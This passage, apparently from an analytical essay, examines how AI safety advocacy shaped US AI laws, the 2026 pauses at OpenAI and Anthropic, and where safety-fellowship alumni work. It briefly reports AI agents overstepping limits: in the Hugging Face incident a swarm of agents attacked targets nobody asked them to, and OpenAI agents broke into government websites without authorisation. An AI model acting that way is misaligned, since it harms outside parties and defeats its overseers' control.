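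That campaign was plainly a response to safety advocacy, or at least to a law that advocates supported. Other legislators may have learned from it that writing such a law is politically risky. The industry may also have learned that its money was unwelcome, which would explain why the networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest expenditure there was $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

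Companies have kept lobbying, especially over audits. A Massachusetts bill would require audits from as early as January 2027, and two trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), wrote to legislators that this raised "significant practical and implementation concerns". Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in the state, in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The accusation is only partly fair, because OpenAI objected to the bill but suggested annual audits on the Illinois model instead, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic, Encode and the Secure AI Project supported the Massachusetts version.

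The attempts to override state AI laws altogether have a wider cause than safety advocacy. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure from the budget bill. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Colorado repealed an AI law before it took effect, after xAI sued and the federal government joined the case on its side. The law firm Akerman describes that law as an attempt to prevent discrimination by algorithms. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills by then, most of them about everyday harms, and companies would have wanted a single national rule even if nobody had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

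### Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. Its clearest response to an event came on July 23, 2026, two days after the Hugging Face disclosure. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that day and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act the same day.

The advocates' influence is easier to see in a more radical bill. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of superintelligence, met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, Transformer reports. That September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize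 Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). One meeting seven months earlier doesn't prove that Yudkowsky and Soares caused the bill, and Sanders had already been attacking billionaires for decades. But the bill comes very close to what they had been asking for, and almost nobody else in politics was asking for it.

Anthropic has been circulating a milder bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. If Anthropic's bill passed as published, a company that grew out of the safety movement would have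 helped override some of the state laws the movement won.

### The accusation of a coordinated campaign

In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, using the Hugging Face incident and the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. About 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter, which came out on July 28.

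Wang traces connections between people. Encode and another non-profit, Guidelight, helped organise the letter. One of Guidelight's leaders spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a foundation that had received money from the movement. Lieu and Obernolte had both accepted donations linked to Anthropic. These connections show that the people involved know one another and share donors, which few of them would deny.

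Public records support a weaker version of the charge. California's legislature listed Encode as a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53, and many safety groups as supporters of SB 53. Those groups worked together openly, registering their support with a committee that printed their names. The list also included trade unions, children's charities and the University of California.

The dates fit the charge less well. The letter appeared five days after the two federal bills, so it could not have prompted them, and Lieu gave the incident as his reason. The incident happened at OpenAI, whose president was paying for the other side's campaign. Wang has a point about speed, because a bill that appears two days after the event it responds to suggests that somebody had a draft ready. But preparing for the next crisis is a standard tactic, and Segerie recommends it openly. Proving more than preparation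 would require drafts or messages that passed between the groups and the two congressmen's offices before July 21.

### A better test

Similar documents would settle much about the state laws. For SB 53, a dated series of drafts noting who asked for each change would be useful. For the RAISE Act, Hochul's correspondence with companies and advocates between June and December 2025 might show whether anyone outside the legislature helped restore the 72-hour deadline. In Illinois, the most important questions are who insisted on audits in the spring of 2026 and whether OpenAI agreed before or after it became clear that the bill would pass.

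Documents can show who wrote a clause, but not what would have happened without its author. Comparing states would help somewhat. If bills about catastrophic AI risk appeared just as often in states where advocates had never lobbied, their lobbying would look much less important. But the comparison would be imperfect because advocates go where they expect to win, and states copy one another, so a bill in Illinois could be the result of lobbying in California.

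An experiment would avoid the first problem. Lobbying groups are too small to brief every legislator at once, so one could choose at random whom to brief first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it briefed 100 legislators and left another 100 for the following year, and that 15 of the first group then sponsored or co-sponsored a safety bill, against 5 of the second. The briefings would have produced about ten extra sponsors. The true effect would probably be larger, because legislators talk to each other and some of the second group would hear the arguments anyway. The main drawback for the group is that it couldn't choose to brief its favourite legislators first, which may matter a lot for someone like Scott Wiener.

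## Whether laws and pledges have slowed development

None of the three state laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. Since the summer of 2026, some companies have promised to slow down anyway, and the federal government briefly took two models off the market. Whether any of these measures delayed AI depends on which part of development they affected.

Research is the search for better ways to build AI, and AI models do a growing share of it. Training turns the results into a model. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and software adjusts it towards whatever scores well. Release gives customers access. A company's researchers can use a model before its release, so a late release doesn't necessarily slow the next model. The delay costs the company revenue but leaves more computers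 free for research.

### Why disclosure is not a speed limit

A law that only requires disclosure doesn't directly slow research, training or release, because a company could publish an alarming report about its newest model and start training a larger one the next day. Publishing can even help the company argue for continuing development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it need not pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its own report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

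Disclosure has more force when a company has made promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so a promise to stop at some level of danger would carry legal weight. But the company writes the plan and can change it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of risk. When a model seemed to reach that level in August 2026, OpenAI paused some work, but it also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

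### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, said governments should impose a moratorium if companies wouldn't quickly agree to pause. No government did, and none of the leading AI companies announced a pause. Anthropic released Claude 2 that July, and Google released its first Gemini models in December. The letter prompted wide discussion of AI risk, but there is no sign that it delayed a model.

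Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pausing AI development in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He says the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

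Amodei ran one of the companies that the letter asked to stop, but this is a reasonable argument about alignment research. It is weaker as an argument about government. California passed SB 53 two and a half years after the letter, and its legislators didn't need more capable models to write it. A six-month pause in AI development would have let them pass it while AI was six months less advanced.

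### The government takes two models off the market

The clearest case of a government holding up a release came three years later and is described in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

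The withdrawal lasted 19 days. It kept products from customers but didn't stop their maker from training new ones. The threat of another withdrawal may matter more, since a company with a billion-dollar product has a strong reason to wait for approval. A full 30-day review before every release would delay each one by up to a month, or less if the company used the time for preparations it had to make anyway. Outsiders can't tell which is happening. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

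Officials' alarm about cyberattacks seems a more likely cause of the June withdrawal than safety advocacy. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, and the administration had tried to override the state laws that advocates supported.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

In their letter of July 28, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), AI employees asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, which required nothing of them at the time. The number of signatories grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,386 by September.

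The letter's signatories said they turned to government because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

Three weeks later OpenAI slowed down alone, at least briefly. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while it tried smaller ones. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also stopped research jobs in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and then let them restart one at a time. On August 18, many jobs involving its unreleased Astra model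 were still waiting to restart.

OpenAI says the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also now runs automated monitors over its models, and estimates that these need about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. This extra computing is still needed after a pause ends.

This pause is the best evidence that safety concerns slowed research as well as training. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development for safety reasons. But the effect on customers was small. By September 11 OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. So many people were using it that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

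### The September essay and the White House accord

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and progress had been drastically faster since roughly that summer. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

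His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Third, the United States and its allies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He expected progress to seem fast even with all three steps.

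The heads of rival companies agreed with Dario Amodei within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). None of the four executives said how much he would slow development.

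In the second half of September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On September 28 it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

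The company had planned to release that model in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Customers therefore waited about two to six weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October the shelved model would have come out.

The day after OpenAI held back its model, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and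 police yourselves." That is close to the opposite of an agreement to slow down, though Amodei welcomed the accord's support for something like his embedded evaluators.

### Anthropic puts off a training run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and pacing in general. It also describes what Anthropic had done without a law.

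Anthropic's most widely reported step was to delay pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

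Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try out a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable.

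OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. Altman and Brockman write that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI, but they also argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### What the delays add up to

| 2026 | Measure | Work delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Release | 19 days |
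| July–August | OpenAI's new security rules for experiments | Research and training | Several weeks for some projects |
| August | OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Training | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI's pause on its most advanced models | Training | Open-ended when announced |
| September | OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | About two to six weeks |
| November | Anthropic's postponed pretraining run | Training | At least six weeks |
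| November | Anthropic's waiting period | Research | 14 days per frontier model |

Adding up the last column would overstate how much AI development slowed, because some of the delays overlapped and each affected only one company. If OpenAI stops for two weeks while it is a week ahead of Anthropic, the world's most advanced model is delayed by about one week.

Customers didn't see much of a slowdown either. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November. On November 17, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). A week earlier, the AI Futures Project had sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Every forecaster in the update now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive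 in 2027. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

The pauses may have slowed AI progress even though it remained fast, because it might have been faster without them. A two-week stop delays more progress when AI is improving quickly. But the forecasters knew about OpenAI's pauses when they shortened their timelines. They assumed there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown when they set the new dates, so they evidently didn't consider the pauses to be one.

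Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This is one reason postponing a training run may do little to slow development. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A company that never exceeded that number would fall outside California's law, however capable its models were. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers use it to test their ideas.

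If algorithms matter that much, a company that postpones training but continues its research recovers much of the lost time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, six weeks of research makes each unit of computing about 23% more productive, so Anthropic's model would start training later but learn more from the same computers.

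Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of the steps Amodei described. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 6% of the delay, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The waiting period causes a longer delay because it affects research. If companies waited 14 days throughout the period in which AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law to set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days, which would increase those delays to about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume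 the rule applies to every small improvement in a model.

These figures are relevant to an old objection to pauses, that progress builds up during a pause and then arrives in a sudden burst. The objection looks mostly right for a delay in training, because research continues, chips accumulate, and the next training run makes up most of the lost progress. The proposed solution is to slow the research itself, either with waiting periods or, as Lifland's group prefers, with a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Chips would still accumulate under a cap, so lifting it suddenly could cause the same burst.

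Amodei also replies that the time can be useful even if progress later catches up. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine for alignment research. If safety researchers learn in six weeks how to prevent some failure, they keep that knowledge when progress speeds up. No one knows how much they can learn in six weeks.

### What made the companies slow down

Advocates had asked for a pause since 2023, but the leading companies didn't pause any training for safety reasons that year. OpenAI did so only after its own agents broke into another company and it found that an unreleased model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. This suggests that warnings alone were not enough and that the incident largely determined the timing. OpenAI told Fortune that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its own statement it named the incident as one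 of two developments that made the work more urgent.

Still, OpenAI had a threshold to apply because it had written one years earlier, when many of the dangers were theoretical. A company where nobody took such dangers seriously would probably have fixed the security hole and carried on training. OpenAI's word "pacing" also echoed the employees' letter, as Fortune noticed. Advocacy seems to have influenced how OpenAI responded to the incident more than when it responded.

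Departing employees added to the pressure. By August, several of OpenAI's senior safety and ethics staff had recently left, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. Siddiqui also mentions resignations and former researchers' viral warnings as background to Altman's new openness to slowing down. Counting these as a separate cause from advocacy makes little sense, because people who resign over safety and then warn the public are advocates, and some came into the field because of earlier warnings.

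There were also political reasons for the pledges. Amodei published his September essay 52 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, such as Bernie Sanders's proposed ban. If so, the ban may have slowed the companies more than the enacted state laws did, even though it never passed, and its backers deserve some credit for the pledges.

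Some of the delays also suited the companies commercially. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, so pausing a training run could free chips for paying customers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prevent the theft of a model that is very expensive to train, whether or not the theft would endanger the public. Still, its November delay is the one most likely to have resulted from safety concern alone, because Amodei says no incident prompted it and he had worked on AI risk since 2016. In Lifland's model, that delay is worth two or three days.

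Anthropic's caution has to be weighed against the company's effect on other developers. Amodei writes that his company can do more to move rivals towards safer practices when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best of those practices are still woefully inadequate. A company that leads the field for most of the year and then waits six weeks has probably not slowed development overall.

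### Can anyone check the pledges?

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's delay might be "safety-washing". The company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next two months on their later training, in which case it would have presented its normal schedule as a sacrifice. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that someone inside the company would expose it if it were false. A third thought Anthropic wouldn't ruin its reputation for such a small gain.

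Those are fair reasons to believe the delay is real, but they rely on trust. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, would be better, and Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator with an employee's access could confirm that no large run started before January. But she could confirm that Anthropic had meant to start in November only if she had seen the plans before the company changed them. Evaluators will therefore be more useful for checking the next delay than this one.

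Checking whether a company has waited long enough is even harder. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that pacing means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. This approach is more sensible than setting a fixed number of weeks, but it depends on knowing when a model is safe. Freedman told Axios that how long the companies' efforts lasted would depend partly on how hard it is to verify alignment.

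### Sacks's dare

David Sacks suspects the companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. On the night Amodei published his September essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

The companies have since done some of what Sacks asked. OpenAI held back a model and paused training, and Anthropic postponed a training run. His test was fair, and the companies have partly met it, though these steps were less burdensome than what they want the law to require.

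Whether the rules would protect large companies depends on the rule. A 90-day wait before using a new frontier model for research would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use that time to catch up. The state laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Mandatory tests by licensed evaluators are more worrying, since a new company would have to pay for them while trying to reach the frontier. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Wanting states to keep that freedom would be unusual for someone trying to capture a regulator, though Anthropic's leaked October bill would have overridden some state laws.

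### If China doesn't slow down

Berkowitz notes that nobody in China had a similar change of heart in September. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most advanced AI may eventually come from China, and the world may get it almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

Amodei accepts much of this objection. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that slowing down more than that would create a serious national security risk. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, so the objection doesn't rule out anything Anthropic or OpenAI has done so far.

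But a lead of 6 to 12 months is too short for much of what Amodei hopes for. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Even if America uses its whole lead, the rest of that time would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down too.

Amodei wants to lengthen the lead over China with export controls on chips. Anthropic has argued that democracies lead in computing power and should avoid helping China catch up. Mowshowitz agrees that America has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

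Chinese companies may also slow down somewhat when American ones do, because they train their models partly on the outputs of American models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason the gap between the two countries has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). If the official is right, delaying the best American model also delays the Chinese companies that copy it, though not any that have learned to make their own advances.

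The AI Futures Project draws a more radical conclusion from the same problem. Lifland calls Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction, but he doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than any US lead over China would last, so it probably requires an international agreement. His group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate very hard. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

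The plan carries an obvious risk: America would give up some of its lead before knowing whether China would agree to anything. Lifland's group accepts this because it considers losing control of superintelligence the greater risk. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could help them warn each other about a swarm of runaway agents, but it doesn't commit either government to slowing down.

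## Where people drawn in by safety concerns end up working

The companies that promised to slow down in 2026 employ many people who came to AI because it frightened them. Whether recruiting such people speeds up AI depends a lot on what they work on. The best records cover graduates of training fellowships, above all MATS, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years when it advertised its summer 2026 programme.

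### What the fellows did next

In 2024 MATS asked everyone from its first four programmes what they were working on, and 72 people (46% of the alumni) answered (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 2024). Of those, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are bad. Another 29% did alignment research independently, bringing the total in safety research to 78%. One person (1.4%) worked in capabilities research.

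MATS later corrected the report to list three alumni who said they worked on capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which few people would call capabilities research. Two of the three had replied too late to count in the percentages, and including them triples the total. The two pretraining jobs matter because 80,000 Hours thinks that training ever larger models probably does more than any other work to bring forward AI that could transform society.

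Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, wrote that the programme's long-term career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. That is far lower than the 2024 survey's ratio of 56 to one, or 35 to one without the independent researchers. Kidd would presumably prefer the higher figures, so his lower one is easier to believe. If his ratio held for all 446 fellows, and all of them worked in one field or the other, about 50 would be working on capabilities.

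MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of 106 of them, is hard to interpret. Its table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort working at an AI safety organisation, but its text gives the range as 50% to 80% or more. The table also shows 50% to 100% of each cohort at a "frontier lab" (a company building the most advanced AI). Across all cohorts, about 95% are at safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, so the table must count at least three-quarters of the respondents in both categories.

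The analysts may have classed Anthropic as a safety organisation, or alumni may have been able to name several employers. The analysis doesn't define either category and has no figure for capabilities work. Without the original questions and answers, the 2025 survey can't support or undermine Kidd's ratio.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships instead of relying on replies. About a third of them were from MATS. Around 80% of the whole group still worked in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. This is another reason to doubt that four-fifths of MATS alumni work at frontier labs.

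Clay told one reader that he had no formal definition of who worked in AI safety and had been "eyeballing it a bit". Another reader asked how many fellows had gone to the companies "creating the risks", and how many of those worked on capabilities. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or about 30 people, worked at such companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety.

Some of those 30 may train larger models, but others may be lawyers, policy staff or security engineers. Clay's data don't distinguish between them because he sorted people by whether they were on a safety team, not by what they worked on. Taken at face value, his figures give about 18 people in safety for each person working outside a safety team at a frontier company, which is between Kidd's ratio and the 2024 survey's.

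### How capabilities work could go uncounted

Of the alumni MATS surveyed in 2024, 72 replied, out of an implied total of about 157. If half of the roughly 85 others worked on safety and a fifth worked on capabilities, the ratio of safety to capabilities workers in the whole group would be a little over five to one, instead of the 56 to one among those who replied. These shares are invented, but it's plausible that people who had left the field were less likely to answer a survey about their contribution to it. Looking people up helps only partly, since Clay could find only those who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn.

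Job titles can also obscure whether someone works on safety. One respondent in 2024 was about to join an Anthropic team that deliberately creates misaligned models to study them. Their title, "Member of Technical Staff", could also belong to someone training a more powerful model.

People also change what they work on after they are hired, sometimes without changing jobs. Kidd described an alumnus who joined a capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as he could, and Anthropic's reassignments in November 2026 also moved people from capabilities to safety. But people can move the other way just as easily, and a one-off survey would miss the change. A survey in 2020, for example, would probably have counted Geoffrey Irving as a safety researcher, though he helped start DeepMind's first large language model that year.

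MATS has tried to measure how likely its fellows are to give up on reducing AI risk. Mentors of the winter 2023–24 group rated each fellow's commitment to that goal out of ten, where five meant that the fellow might abandon it if it became too inconvenient. The median score was eight, and 85% of fellows got at least six. One critic objected that many of the mentors worked at AI companies, and so were poor judges of whether somebody wanted to work there for the wrong reasons. Kidd answered that those mentors had given slightly lower scores than the others, averaging 7.3 against 8.0. This suggests that they weren't especially lenient, but mentors can't know how a fellow's commitment will change after several years on a very large salary.

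Even a perfect count of where fellows end up working wouldn't show what they would have done without the fellowship. One alumnus told MATS that without the programme he probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and he was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. Others would have worked on capabilities without a way into safety. A fellowship that sends one person in nine to capabilities research could therefore reduce the total number of people doing it.

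Still, in all of these sources, most fellows whose work is known stay in safety. The lowest ratio is Kidd's eight to one, and I see no evidence in the data that fellowships mainly supply capabilities teams.

### Recruits who never took a fellowship

Safety fellows are a tiny part of the AI industry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the data company Zeki tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies. There have been too few fellows to account for most of these people, and the Coefficient Giving survey didn't cover most of them either.

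In his November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible or positive practice. He asks those recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

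Amodei uses the phrase "Race to the Top" for a process in which one company shows that a safer way of working is possible, and competition for staff, and sometimes for customers or good press, pushes its rivals to copy it. He says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

The idea has some outside support. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 policy on which safeguards its models would need as they became more capable influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. OpenAI's version was the Preparedness Framework, so Anthropic may have contributed a little to OpenAI's pause in August 2026. But rivals could have copied the policy because regulators or journalists liked it, even if no job candidates mentioned it.

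Amodei admits a tension between pulling rivals towards safety and speeding up the field, and a single hire can do both. If an excellent engineer picks Anthropic for its safety policy, rivals have a reason to copy the policy. But the engineer also makes Anthropic's next model better, which gives rivals a reason to hurry.

How much a safety-motivated hire speeds up AI depends on where she would otherwise have worked. The candidates Amodei describes had offers from other AI companies. Most would presumably have accepted one, so Anthropic's reputation changed which company they joined without adding people to the industry. The hires who speed up AI most are those who joined Anthropic because it seemed careful and would have refused to work for any company they considered reckless. Amodei doesn't say how many of them there are.

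### Is it the safety or the shares?

By independent measures, Anthropic is very good at attracting and keeping staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to one. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. SignalFire thought some of the movement was unsurprising, because Anthropic was the sought-after new start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff to lose.

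Zeki's newer figures show the same pattern. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about two by the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, more than to any other company.

None of this shows that safety was the attraction. Nolan asked five current and former DeepMind employees why people were leaving. They mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". Safety wasn't among the reasons they gave, though five people can't represent everyone who left.

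OpenAI's growth is another reason for caution. Its research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, even though several of its best-known safety researchers left in protest. Anthropic's has grown by 152% a year, from a smaller base. A reputation for responsibility may explain part of the difference, but OpenAI's growth suggests that a company can nearly double its technical staff every year without one.

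### How many of the recruits work on safety

Most new employees at these companies don't do research of any kind. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. They caution that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so these figures describe what the companies were looking for, not who already worked there.

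The usual figure for the share of existing staff who work on safety comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%). About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

McAleese had counted only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI six months earlier. The company can't plausibly have hired 185 more in that time, so the two counts must rest on very different definitions. Olson's count may include people who stop chatbots from giving harmful answers today, whereas McAleese was counting people who research the dangers of much more advanced systems. By McAleese's figures, safety staff would be less than 1% of the four companies' employees.

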